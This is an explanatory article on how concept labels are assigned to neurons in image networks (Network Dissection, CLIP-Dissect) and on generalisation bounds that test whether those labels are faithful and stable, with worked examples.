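# Can the concept labels given to neurons be guaranteed? Faithfulness and stability in neuron identification

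## How a neuron is given a label, and what could be wrong with it

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron turns the network's input into one number, its activation, which later layers use. Neurons learn what to respond to during training; engineers don't choose it. Researchers have repeatedly found neurons in trained image networks with a recognisable pattern, such as one whose activation is high on pictures of table lamps and low on most other things. Neuron identification attaches a short label such as "lamp" or "bus" to a neuron by comparing its activations with the presence of candidate concepts in a set of test images. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

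For years, researchers labelled neurons by hand. As Barez and colleagues recount, Zeiler and Fergus inspected the filters of an image classifier in 2014 and found edge detectors in its early layers, while others inspected text networks neuron by neuron and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. This became impractical once layers had thousands of units, and since 2017 programs have done most of the labelling. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) report that their program labels every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, in just under four minutes. At that rate nobody looks at the labels one by one, so any confidence in them has to come from the procedure.

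A wrong label can do harm. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its decision is attributed to a neuron labelled "lung opacity", but the neuron actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. A clinician who believes the label would have a false medical reason to trust the prediction.

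### Neuron identification as one formula

Yan and colleagues state the task in a form that allows proofs. They define a neuron as a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a real number. In a convolutional network, which slides the same filters across the whole image, a unit (a "channel") produces a two-dimensional grid of activations, and most methods reduce the grid to one number by taking its average or maximum. The definition also covers a weighted sum of neurons, which researchers call a direction in activation space, and a feature of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations using many components, each of which is rarely active.

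A concept is a function as well. We cannot compare the word "cat" directly with a column of activations, so we replace it with a function $c$ that returns, for each input, the probability that a cat is present. If people have annotated the images, $c(x)$ is 0 or 1; if a vision-language model supplies the estimates, it can be anything in between. The user reads a word, but the neuron was matched to a particular annotator's or model's way of deciding where that word applies. Strictly speaking, two annotators who disagree about which images contain cats therefore supply two different concepts.

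The search also needs a concept set $C$, the finite list of candidates, and a probing dataset $D_{\text{probe}}$ of $n$ inputs on which to compare neuron and concepts. Last comes a similarity metric, a score for how well a concept matches a neuron. Neuron identification is then

$$\hat c \;=\; \underset{c\,\in\, C}{\arg\max}\;\; \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f, c; D_{\text{probe}}),$$

that is, the label is the concept in $C$ with the highest measured similarity to the neuron.

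The hat on "sim" marks a similarity measured on $n$ inputs. It estimates the true similarity, $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$, over the whole input distribution, which nobody can observe. For example, suppose the metric is accuracy and each activation is recorded as 1 (fires) or 0 (does not fire). The true similarity is then the probability $\mathbb{P}(f(x)=c(x))$, and the measured one is the fraction of the $n$ images on which $f(x_i)=c(x_i)$. Yan and colleagues bound the distance between the two, assuming the images are independent draws from that distribution.

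The argmax always returns the best-fitting concept in $C$, even when the neuron responds to a pattern that no concept in $C$ describes. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) therefore calls a neuron interpretable only if its best similarity exceeds a threshold, which depends on the labelling method. So any label involves at least two separate decisions: which concept fits best, and whether it fits well enough to report.

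### Network Dissection: comparing masks

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the method on which most later ones are based. It uses Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"), an image collection that they merged from five existing datasets. They also merged synonyms across the datasets and kept only labels with at least ten images. The labels cover 11 colours, 47 textures, 468 scenes and 584 objects, as well as materials and object parts. Most annotations are masks, which mark the pixels where the labelled thing appears, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts for "cat", "leg" and "black".

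For a convolutional unit $k$ the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pass every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation map $A_k(x)$, a coarse grid of numbers.
2. Collect the activations from all grid positions in all images, and find the level $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed: $\mathbb{P}(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. The result is $S_k(x)$.
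4. Mark the pixels where $S_k(x) \ge T_k$. This gives a binary mask $M_k(x)$ of where the unit "fires".
5. Compare $M_k(x)$ with the annotated mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$.

The comparison in the last step is intersection over union (IoU), with pixel counts summed over the dataset before the division:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} \;=\; \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

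The score is 1 if the unit fires on exactly the pixels of the concept and 0 if the masks do not overlap. Since no source dataset covers every kind of label, the sums for a concept include only images with at least one label of the same category. Otherwise, a texture photograph that nobody had checked for objects would count as evidence against "bus". Bau and colleagues treat the unit as a detector of $c$ if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold for one unit, they keep the one with the highest score.

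A cut-off of 0.04 is low. Two masks of equal area reach it if they share about 8% of that area. The cut-off is low partly because step 2 makes the unit fire on roughly 0.5% of positions, whatever it responds to. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the IoU therefore cannot rise above about 0.1, even if every firing pixel lies on the concept. A concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels could hardly reach 0.04. These figures are rough because interpolation and the restriction to one category both shift the shares. Scores for common and rare concepts are thus not directly comparable, and a low IoU can result from the threshold as much as from the unit.

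Bau and colleagues report that the choice of cut-off changed how many units count as detectors in each network but not how the networks ranked. That was enough for their purpose, which was to compare whole layers and networks by the number of distinct concepts their units detect. People have since used the method to label individual units, and a stable ranking is much weaker support for those labels.

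Users of Network Dissection have to trust its annotations. For most concepts these are masks drawn by people, which users can check by looking at the images. Relying on annotations also limits the method to a closed vocabulary. A unit that matches an understandable concept outside Broden will score badly, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, and adding the concept means paying people to outline it in new images.

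### CLIP-Dissect: comparing with a second model

Oikarinen and Weng replaced the masks with another network, CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, and training pushes the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart. The inner product of an image vector and a text vector then serves as a score for how well the text fits the image. The probing images need no labels, so any collection can be used. The concept set can be any list of words; by default they use the 20,000 most common English words.

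The first step is to compute a matrix $P$ with one row per image and one column per word, where $P_{i,m}$ is the inner product of image $i$ with word $t_m$. The second is to run the same images through the network under study and average each neuron's activation map into one number per image. The third is to find the column of $P$ that best matches the neuron's activations. Plain cosine similarity does this badly, and Oikarinen and Weng suspect the reason is that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. They prefer a soft version of weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI).

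The hard version is easier to follow. Let $B_k$ be the set of images that activate neuron $k$ most. For each image, turn the row of $P$ into probabilities over the word list with a softmax, $p(t_m \mid x_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(a P_{i,:})_m$, where $a$ is a constant that controls how peaked the probabilities are. Multiply over the images in $B_k$ to get the probability $p(t_m \mid B_k)$ that the word describes all of them. Then subtract a penalty for words that would describe almost any set of images:

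$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t_m, k) = \log p(t_m\mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t_m).$$

The trouble is that nobody knows how many images belong in $B_k$, and the right number may differ between neurons. SoftWPMI gives each image a probability of membership instead:

$$\mathrm{softwpmi}(t_m,k) = \sum_{x\in D_{\text{probe}}} \log\Bigl(1 + p(x\in B_k)\,\bigl(p(t_m\mid x)-1\bigr)\Bigr) - \lambda \log p(t_m).$$

If the membership probability is 0, the image contributes $\log 1 = 0$, and if it is 1, the term reduces to the hard version. Oikarinen and Weng let the probability fall linearly from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth and set it to 0 for all others, with $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 10$. They chose these values by trial and error, since the derivation does not fix them. The softening limits how much one odd image can lower the score. When CLIP assigns the word almost no probability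 on the top image, the score drops by at most about 6.2 ($-\log 0.002$), whereas under the hard version the drop has no limit.

Two details of this score sit awkwardly with the tidy definition above. Because the softmax runs over the whole word list, the value of "bus" on a given image depends on whether the list also contains "coach", so the concept is not a function that exists independently of $C$. And the penalty term $p(t_m)$ is an average over the neurons in the same layer, so a neuron's label can in principle change because its neighbours are different. (Yan and colleagues, when they test WPMI, use a variant in which the penalty comes from the concept's average value over the data. That removes the dependence on neighbours.)

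Users of CLIP-Dissect have to trust CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng say the method should work only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well, and that it is likely to fail on astronomical images. It also ignores where in the image a neuron responds, which makes low-level patterns harder to identify. In one demonstration, they used CIFAR-100 as the probing set, a collection of small images that contains no birds, and CLIP-Dissect still correctly labeled the neuron for the little blue heron, using pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. As they point out, this is an advantage over methods that need annotated examples. But it also means that an image can have a relatively high CLIP score for "heron" without containing a heron, while $c(x)$ is supposed to indicate that the concept is in the image.

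Both methods cover only a small part of the neuron's behaviour. Network Dissection treats every activation below the top 0.5% as "does not fire". CLIP-Dissect uses 100 images, which is 0.2% of the 50,000 in the validation set of ImageNet, the standard collection for training and testing image classifiers. Oikarinen and Weng say that some neurons may do different things at different ranges of activation, and that current methods, including theirs, will mostly miss this.

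### Five metrics from one table

IoU is one of several similarity metrics, and most of the others are calculated from the same small table. In an example with invented numbers, there are 1,000 images, the neuron counts as "firing" on the 5% with the highest activations, and the candidate label is "bus".

| | bus present | no bus |
|---|---|---|
| **neuron fires** | 30 | 20 |
| **neuron does not fire** | 10 | 940 |

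| Metric | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all images on which firing and presence agree | 970/1,000 = 0.97 |
| IoU | images with both, divided by images with at least one | 30/60 = 0.50 |
| Recall | share of bus images on which the neuron fires | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Precision | share of firing images that contain a bus | 30/50 = 0.60 |

This example counts images, whereas Network Dissection counts pixels, but the formula for IoU is the same. Accuracy is high mainly because most images have no bus and do not make the neuron fire. Even the label "unicorn", present in none of the 1,000 images, would have an accuracy of 0.95. Finding out which metrics reliably rank the right label first requires experiments on neurons with known functions, and the answer depends heavily on how rare the concept is.

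AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen image without it. The table isn't enough to calculate it, because AUROC uses the raw activations and the table records only whether the neuron fired. The example has 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs of a bus image and a bus-free one. In 28,200 pairs, the neuron fires only for the bus image, so the bus image has the higher activation. In 200 pairs, it fires only for the bus-free image, so the order is reversed. In the remaining 10,000 pairs, both activations are on the same side of the threshold, so the table doesn't show which is higher. Depending on the order within these pairs, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.99.

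*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "recall" for the share of firing inputs that contain the concept and "precision" for the share of concept inputs on which the neuron fires. Yan and colleagues, in a paper by the same three people from the same year, use the two names the other way round. Both usages are valid, because they depend on what is being predicted. The definitions in the table treat the neuron as a classifier for buses, so the presence of a bus is the truth and the firing is the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a tool for predicting when the neuron fires, so the firing is the truth and the presence of a bus is the prediction. The quantity that Yan and colleagues call AUROC also has a different name in the other paper, "inverse AUC".

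An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows the difference. A neuron responds to pets, and the six probing images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so it fires on the first three. If the neuron is labelled "animal", every firing image contains an animal, but only half of the animal images make the neuron fire. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore report a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and conclude that recall cannot distinguish "pet" from the overly broad "animal". Under the definitions in the table above, that conclusion would apply to precision instead. Yan and colleagues seem to have mixed up the two names, since they cite a 2014 paper by Zhou and colleagues as an example of precision in one place and of recall in another. Here recall always means the share of concept inputs on which the neuron fires, and precision the share of firing inputs that contain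 the concept. IoU is the same under either naming.

### Faithful to what, stable under what

Whether a label is any good splits into several questions, and the literature tends to put them under two words.

For Yan and colleagues, a label is faithful if the chosen concept has high similarity to the neuron over the whole input distribution, not just on the $n$ images at hand. This definition is precise enough to prove theorems about, but it depends on the choice of probing data, concept set $C$ and similarity metric. The input distribution is the one behind the probing data, which for Broden is a blend of five annotated collections rather than a natural population of images. The chosen concept is the best one in $C$ according to the metric, and it may still be a poor match for the neuron.

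A label with high similarity can still mislead, and Oikarinen and colleagues sort most such failures into two kinds. A label is too generic if it covers inputs that don't activate the neuron, as "animal" does for the pets neuron. This kind includes labels that leave out a necessary context, such as "bird" for a neuron that fires only on flying birds. It also includes spurious correlations, where all the strongly activating images share a property that isn't enough to activate the neuron. A label is too specific if it leaves out part of what activates the neuron, as "dog" does for the pets neuron.

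None of this touches what the network does with the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish input-based explanations, which approximate the function from the input to the unit's activation, from output-based ones, which approximate a different function altogether. Split the network at layer $l$, where the neuron sits. Hold all other units in that layer at their values for the input $x$, set the neuron to some number $z$, and run the remaining layers:

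$$z \;\longmapsto\; f^{\,l+1:L}\bigl(z,\; f^{\,0:l}_{\neg k}(x)\bigr).$$

This function describes how the network's output changes as the neuron's value changes. It is the causal sense of faithfulness, and similarity does not measure it. A neuron might fire on every bus and nothing else while the later layers give it almost no weight. The label "bus" would then describe its activations very well but explain almost nothing about the network's answers. Oikarinen and colleagues deal only with the input side, but think an ideal explanation would cover both sides, possibly with a different description for each.

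A neuron's label is stable if it stays the same when the probing data change. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes the pipeline common to neuron identification methods and shows that Network Dissection uses the probing data both to set the activation threshold and to compute the similarity. A change in the data can therefore alter the label through either step. Yan and colleagues describe stability in general terms, as consistency "across different probing datasets", but their procedure resamples images from a single probing dataset. It tests whether the label depends on which images happen to be drawn from that dataset, not whether the label would stay the same with images from another source.

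The chest X-ray example shows that a label can be faithful and stable under resampling but still wrong in the sense that matters to a clinician. Suppose that nearly all the probing films with lung opacity come from the hospital whose markings excite the neuron, and that the concept set contains "lung opacity" but no entry for markings. The two properties then almost coincide, so the similarity between "lung opacity" and the neuron is high, both as measured on the films and over the distribution they came from. "Lung opacity" would be chosen nearly every time the films were redrawn from that distribution. But the similarity would fall sharply on films from a second hospital that show opacity without the markings, because the neuron responds to the markings.

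A label can also be unstable without being bad. If the word list contains both "bus" and "coach", a neuron for large road vehicles may get one or the other depending on the draw, and both would be fine.

### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. All of the above assumes a monosemantic neuron, which responds to only one.

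O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, looked for such neurons in a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and grouped those that lay close together in the layer's activation space. The images for neuron 35 formed two groups, apples and sports scenes, plus a group of three net-like patterns that the procedure discarded as too small. The images for neuron 16 formed a single group of elliptical shapes. Most of the neurons they analysed in this layer showed some polysemanticity. One explanation they consider is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

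Even so, a result from Bau and colleagues supports labelling single neurons. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotated layer holds exactly the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation, yet Network Dissection found 80% fewer distinct concepts in it. Individual neurons line up with human concepts far better than random directions do, though many of them can still respond to several concepts.

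How many concepts a neuron has also depends on where one draws the line between concepts. Neuron 1 in the study by O'Mahony and colleagues responds to underwater scenes. The procedure either splits it into "underwater" and "scuba diver" or leaves it whole, depending on how far apart two groups of images must be to stay separate. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts a neuron for airplanes and airports as monosemantic, but notes that these could be treated as two concepts or as one, "aviation". The same paper counts a neuron for donuts and carrots as polysemantic, though it might count as monosemantic if the concept set included "food". Attempts to measure polysemanticity have the same problem. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a neuron by splitting its example images into groups and measuring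 how far the groups' embeddings diverge, with the number of groups set to two in all experiments.

One remedy is to give a neuron more than one label. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes a variant of its labelling method that returns several top candidate labels and drops those too similar to one another. For one unit in an early layer of ResNet-50, the variant gives polka dots and metal textures, mostly in black and white.

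Under the one-label formula, a polysemantic neuron is a problem for both faithfulness and stability. If a probing set contains 50 images of apples and 50 of sports pitches, and a neuron fires on all 100 and on nothing else, the labels "apple" and "sports pitch" each have perfect recall, a precision of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.5. Each label describes half of what the neuron does. Because their scores are tied, a few extra apples in the next draw of images are enough to decide which label the user sees.

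## Generalisation bounds: when measured similarity can be trusted

In the example of the apples and the sports pitches, two concepts tied, and a few extra images decided which one the user saw. More often, one concept leads slightly, and the user needs to know how much of that lead could be due to chance in the choice of images. Machine learning has long had a similar problem. A model usually does better on its training data than on new data, because training partly fits the model to chance patterns in that sample. A generalisation bound is a limit on this difference. Yan and colleagues adapt such bounds to neuron labels.

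### Labelling as learning in reverse

People who train an image classifier start with images and fixed human labels $y(x)$. They then search a set $H$ of possible networks for the one with the lowest loss $\hat L$, which measures disagreement with the labels:

$$\hat h \;=\; \underset{h\,\in\,H}{\arg\min}\;\; \hat L(h; D_{\text{train}}).$$

Neuron identification has the same form as learning, but with the roles exchanged. The network is already trained, so $f$ is fixed, and we search human concepts for the one that agrees best with $f$. Yan and colleagues therefore describe neuron identification as roughly the inverse of learning.

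The exchange makes one part of the mathematics easier because the concept set $C$ is finite, so it is enough to count its members. Bounds for a set of networks with real-valued weights need fairly elaborate tools because that set is infinite.

In one respect, neuron identification is harder than ordinary learning, because the number of positive images depends on the candidate concept. In ordinary learning the labels are fixed, so every candidate network is evaluated on the same number of bus images. In neuron identification, the scores of "sky" and "little blue heron" may rest on very different amounts of evidence, even if both come from the same 50,000 images.

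### The theorem and its proof

Take a single concept $c$, chosen before anyone looks at the images. Yan and colleagues define the convergence rate $r(f, D_{\text{probe}}, \delta)$ as a distance that satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c;D_{\text{probe}})-\mathrm{sim}(f,c)\bigr| \ge r(f,D_{\text{probe}},\delta)\Bigr] \le \delta .$$

The failure probability $\delta$ applies to the random draw of images. If researchers drew many probing datasets of the same size from the same source, the measured similarity would be off by $r$ or more in at most a fraction $\delta$ of them.

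This isn't enough for a label, because the argmax uses the scores to select the concept, and the top score is often partly due to luck. Suppose someone tosses 1,198 fair coins 50 times each, with one coin for each concept that Yan and colleagues count in Broden. Each coin has about a 1 in 770 chance of landing heads at least 36 times. We can expect one or two of the coins to do this, and anyone who saw only the best coin would think it was biased.

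Theorem 3.1 of Yan and colleagues corrects for the search. It assumes that $C$ is finite and that the probing images are independent draws from one distribution. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{c\in C}\bigl|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c;D_{\text{probe}})-\mathrm{sim}(f,c)\bigr| \;\le\; r\Bigl(f,D_{\text{probe}},\tfrac{\delta}{|C|}\Bigr),$$

where the supremum on the left is simply the largest error over all concepts in the list. The proof is short.

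1. Apply the one-concept bound to every concept in $C$, but with the stricter failure probability $\delta/|C|$.
2. The probability that at least one of these bounds fails is no larger than the sum of their separate failure probabilities. This is the union bound. The sum is $|C|\cdot\delta/|C| = \delta$.
3. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ none of them fails, and every measured similarity in the list is within $r$ of its true value.

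The union bound holds however the concepts are related, so it can be looser than necessary. It counts "bus" and "coach" as two separate chances of error, although nearly the same images would cause both errors. Yan and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect that tighter bounds are possible for particular concept sets.

Corollary 3.2 compares the chosen label $\hat c$ with the concept $c^*$ that has the highest true similarity in $C$. Write $r$ for the right-hand side of the theorem. Then, again with probability at least $1-\delta$,

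$$\mathrm{sim}(f,\hat c)\;\ge\;\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,\hat c)-r\;\ge\;\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c^*)-r\;\ge\;\mathrm{sim}(f,c^*)-2r .$$

The outer two steps use the theorem. The middle step holds because $\hat c$ has the highest measured score by definition. The cost is $2r$ because luck can work twice, by inflating the score of the winner and by deflating the score of the concept that should have won. (In the appendix, the proof drops the division by $|C|$. This is evidently a slip, since the corollary itself has it.)

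This guarantees that the returned label's true similarity is at least its measured score minus $r$, and that no other concept in the list has a true similarity more than $2r$ higher. It also guarantees that the procedure returns $c^*$ if $c^*$ leads every other concept by more than $2r$ in true similarity.

### Rates for the common metrics

Using the theorem numerically requires $r$ for the chosen metric. The derivations treat a concept as present or absent and, except for AUROC, a neuron as firing or not.

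Accuracy is the easiest. Give each image a 1 if firing and presence agree and a 0 if they don't. Measured accuracy is the average of these $n$ independent numbers, and true accuracy is their expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl[\,|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}-\mathrm{sim}|\ge\varepsilon\,\bigr]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. The result is

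$$r_{\text{acc}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Halving $r$ therefore takes four times as many images. The theorem replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/|C|$, which adds only $\ln|C|$ to the numerator, so even a very long list of concepts loosens the bound only slightly.

AUROC is an average over pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. Pairs that share an image aren't independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Yan and colleagues take the rate from Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2004), in *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, who use a more general inequality by McDiarmid. It covers any quantity $\varphi$ calculated from independent inputs, provided that replacing input $k$ can change $\varphi$ by at most some amount $d_k$:

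$$\mathbb{P}\bigl[\,|\varphi-\mathbb{E}\varphi|\ge\varepsilon\,\bigr]\le 2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}\Bigr).$$

Suppose that $a$ images contain the concept and $b$ do not, which makes $ab$ pairs. Replacing one image that has the concept affects $b$ of these pairs, so the AUROC changes by at most $b/ab = 1/a$. Replacing one image without the concept changes it by at most $1/b$. The sum of squares is then $a/a^2 + b/b^2 = 1/a+1/b = n/(ab)$. If $\rho = a/n$ is the frequency of the concept, $ab/n$ equals $\rho(1-\rho)n$, and solving for $\varepsilon$ as before gives

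$$r_{\text{AUROC}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}} .$$

Since $\rho(1-\rho)$ is at most 1/4, AUROC needs at least four times as many images as accuracy does for the same guarantee. For a concept that appears in one image in a thousand, it needs about a thousand times as many. The derivation works whether a tied pair counts as half a success, as in Agarwal and colleagues, or as a failure, as in the formula of Yan and colleagues.

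Agarwal and colleagues study the usual learning problem, in which the labels are fixed and the function is chosen. Their functions rank items, such as documents in a search, and are judged against labels of relevance. For a function chosen from a finite class $F$, they use the same union bound as Yan and colleagues and get $\ln|F|$ in place of $\ln|C|$.

For the remaining metrics, Yan and colleagues observe that each is an accuracy measured on part of the data:

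$$\text{recall}=\mathbb{P}(f=c\mid c=1),\qquad \text{precision}=\mathbb{P}(f=c\mid f=1),\qquad \text{IoU}=\mathbb{P}(f=c\mid f=1\text{ or }c=1).$$

Recall is measured only on the images that contain the concept, where agreement means that the neuron fires. These images are still independent draws from the part of the distribution that contains the concept, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with their number in place of $n$. The same reasoning works for precision and IoU with other subsets.

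All five rates then fit one formula,

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}},$$

in which only the effective sample size $m$ differs.

| Metric | Effective sample size $m$ |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | all $n$ images |
| AUROC | $\rho(1-\rho)n$ |
| Recall | images with the concept |
| Precision | images on which the neuron fires |
| IoU | images with the concept, firing, or both |

The paper's table of rates defines the terms for these subsets as fractions of the probing dataset, but the formulas need the number of images, which the appendix correctly uses when deriving the rate for recall. With fractions, the numbers in the example below give recall an $r$ of about 73 for a concept present in 0.1% of images, although recall cannot exceed 1. The bound would also not shrink as the dataset grew. Yan and colleagues posted the preprint on 19 December 2025 and had not revised it by February 2026. Their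 project page states an assumption missing from the preprint, that the metric lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality requires the metric to be bounded.

### A worked example

This example uses the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, the 1,198 Broden concepts and a failure probability of 0.05. The neuron fires on the top 5% of images, or 2,500. The candidate concept is present in 50 images, and the neuron fires on 45 of them. Fifty is realistic because the validation set averages 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Bau and colleagues report an average of 38 images per scene concept in Broden.

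The numerator is $\ln(2\times 1{,}198/0.05)\approx 10.78$ for every metric.

| Metric | $m$ | Measured value | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50,000 | 0.951 | 0.010 |
| AUROC | about 50 | between 0.86 and 0.995 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 50 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Precision | 2,500 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| IoU | 2,505 | 0.018 | 0.046 |

(As in the earlier bus example, the counts give only a range for the AUROC.)

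Accuracy seems best if judged by $r$ alone, which would be only 0.012 even with 20,000 concepts instead of 1,198, but $r$ has to be compared with the differences between labels, and for accuracy these are tiny. For this neuron, any concept with 50 images has an accuracy between 0.949 and 0.951, whether all 50 make it fire or none do. That range is a fifth of $r$. Tests with known answers confirm that accuracy is bad at telling labels apart.

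Recall, by contrast, has a high measured value, but the theorem only guarantees that the true value is at least 0.57. Corollary 3.2 gives an even weaker guarantee, since it allows another concept with 50 images to have recall up to 0.66 higher.

The bound for IoU is useless here, because a measured value of 0.018 with a possible error of 0.046 is compatible with a true IoU of zero. The bound is this loose partly because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the spread of the data and so has to allow for the worst case, a share near one half. Shares near 0 or 1 fluctuate much less. At 0.018 the variance is about one fourteenth of the worst case, and an interval that uses this variance has a half-width of roughly 0.01. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities, runs from about 0.009 to 0.032 at the same failure probability. If concept and neuron were unrelated,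 they would share only two or three images and the IoU would be about 0.001, so even the lower end of the interval is about nine times the chance level.

The exact interval helps much less for recall, raising the lower bound only from 0.57 to about 0.63, because fifty images are a small sample for ruling out errors on 1,198 concepts at once.

### The rate depends on the concept

Theorem 3.1 uses a single $r$ for all concepts in $C$. The rates for accuracy and precision are the same for every concept, but those for AUROC, recall and IoU depend on the concept. For those three metrics, the theorem read literally requires the largest $r$ of any concept in $C$, so the rarest concept would determine the guarantee for every label. In Broden, a concept can have as few as ten images, which gives an $r$ of 0.73 for recall.

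The proof doesn't require this. Give each concept its own rate $r_c$, still at failure probability $\delta/|C|$. The union bound works as before, and the chain of inequalities ends in

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,\hat c)\ge \mathrm{sim}(f,c^*)-r_{\hat c}-r_{c^*}.$$

A common concept's bound stays tight even if the list contains many rare concepts. A rare concept with a modest score can still be the better label, because its $r_c$ is large.

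The averages that Bau and colleagues give for Broden show how much the rates differ. Suppose someone scored whole images by recall, again with 1,198 concepts and a failure probability of 0.05. A concept with the average number of images for its category would have these rates:

| Category | Average images per concept | $r$ for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 38 | 0.38 |
| Texture | 140 | 0.20 |
| Object | 491 | 0.10 |
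| Part | 854 | 0.08 |
| Material | 1,703 | 0.06 |
| Colour | 59,250 | 0.01 |

The size of the whole dataset doesn't appear, because images without the concept contribute nothing to recall.

Yan and colleagues advise users to collect data until the effective sample size is large enough. An $r$ of 0.05 for recall requires about 2,160 images with the concept, which means drawing more than two million at random if one image in a thousand has it. Recall and AUROC don't depend on how common the concept is, and the AUROC bound of Agarwal and colleagues holds for any fixed number of images with and without it. For these two measures, users can therefore deliberately add images that contain the concept instead of drawing so many at random. The added images should be a random sample of the images in the original source that contain the concept. A web search for "bus" returns mostly clean, centred buses,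 and recall on those could be quite different from recall on buses in the source. Precision and IoU do depend on how common the concept is, so extra concept images would distort them unless the user weights the images to restore the original proportions.

### Images are independent, pixels are not

Yan and colleagues say that most existing methods, including Network Dissection, meet their assumptions. That claim needs some care for Network Dissection, because its IoU counts pixels, which are not independent within an image. A scene label covers every pixel of an image, and the method interpolates the unit's activations from a coarse grid, so neighbouring pixels are almost copies of one another. Suppose 50 images of a scene have 10,000 pixels each. Treating the 500,000 pixels as independent samples would give an $r$ of 0.003 for recall. If the pixels within each image all behave alike, the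 correct figure is 0.33, as in the worked example.

The remedy is to treat each image as one sample. Let $I$ be the share of an image where the unit's mask and the concept's mask overlap, and $U$ the share that at least one of them covers. If all images have the same size, the pooled IoU exceeds the 0.04 cut-off exactly when the average of $I-0.04\,U$ is positive. The value for each image lies between −0.04 and 0.96, and these values are independent if the images are, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again.

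The resulting bound is too loose for this purpose. A unit in Network Dissection fires on only about 0.5% of positions, which keeps the average below 0.005, so even a perfect detector would need more than 200,000 images to pass. An interval that uses the actual variance is much tighter, as with IoU in the worked example. Bootstrap methods that resample whole images are another option.

Network Dissection also departs from the theorem by scoring each concept only on images with labels for that concept's category, so "bus" and "striped" are scored on different sets of images. Each score can be close to its true value, but the two true values belong to different distributions. The corollary then compares the winner with a "best" concept measured on different images. Users can avoid this by comparing concepts only within one category or by annotating every image for every concept.

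### Choices made after seeing the data

The theorem treats $f$ as a fixed function. In practice, whether a neuron "fires" depends on a threshold computed from the probing images. Changing one image may move the threshold and change whether the neuron fires on other images, so the agreements used to compute accuracy or IoU are not strictly independent.

With many images the effect is small. If the top 5% of 50,000 images set the threshold, the true share of inputs above it will usually lie between 4.8% and 5.2%. Recall at a threshold $T$ is the share of concept images with activation above $T$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of this share for all thresholds at once, with the same $r$ that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one, so the recall bound holds even when the threshold is chosen from the data. The precision bound also holds, because given the threshold, the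 images above it are still independent draws from the part of the distribution where the neuron fires. Both guarantees apply to the threshold actually used, which may not be exactly the top 5% of the population. AUROC avoids the problem because it needs no threshold for the neuron.

The concept set poses a greater risk, because people are tempted to change it. If a researcher sees that a neuron's top images all show herons and adds "heron" to the list, they have used the data to choose the concept. Dividing $\delta$ by the length of the list then no longer corrects for the search, since the researcher would have added a different word if the images had been different.

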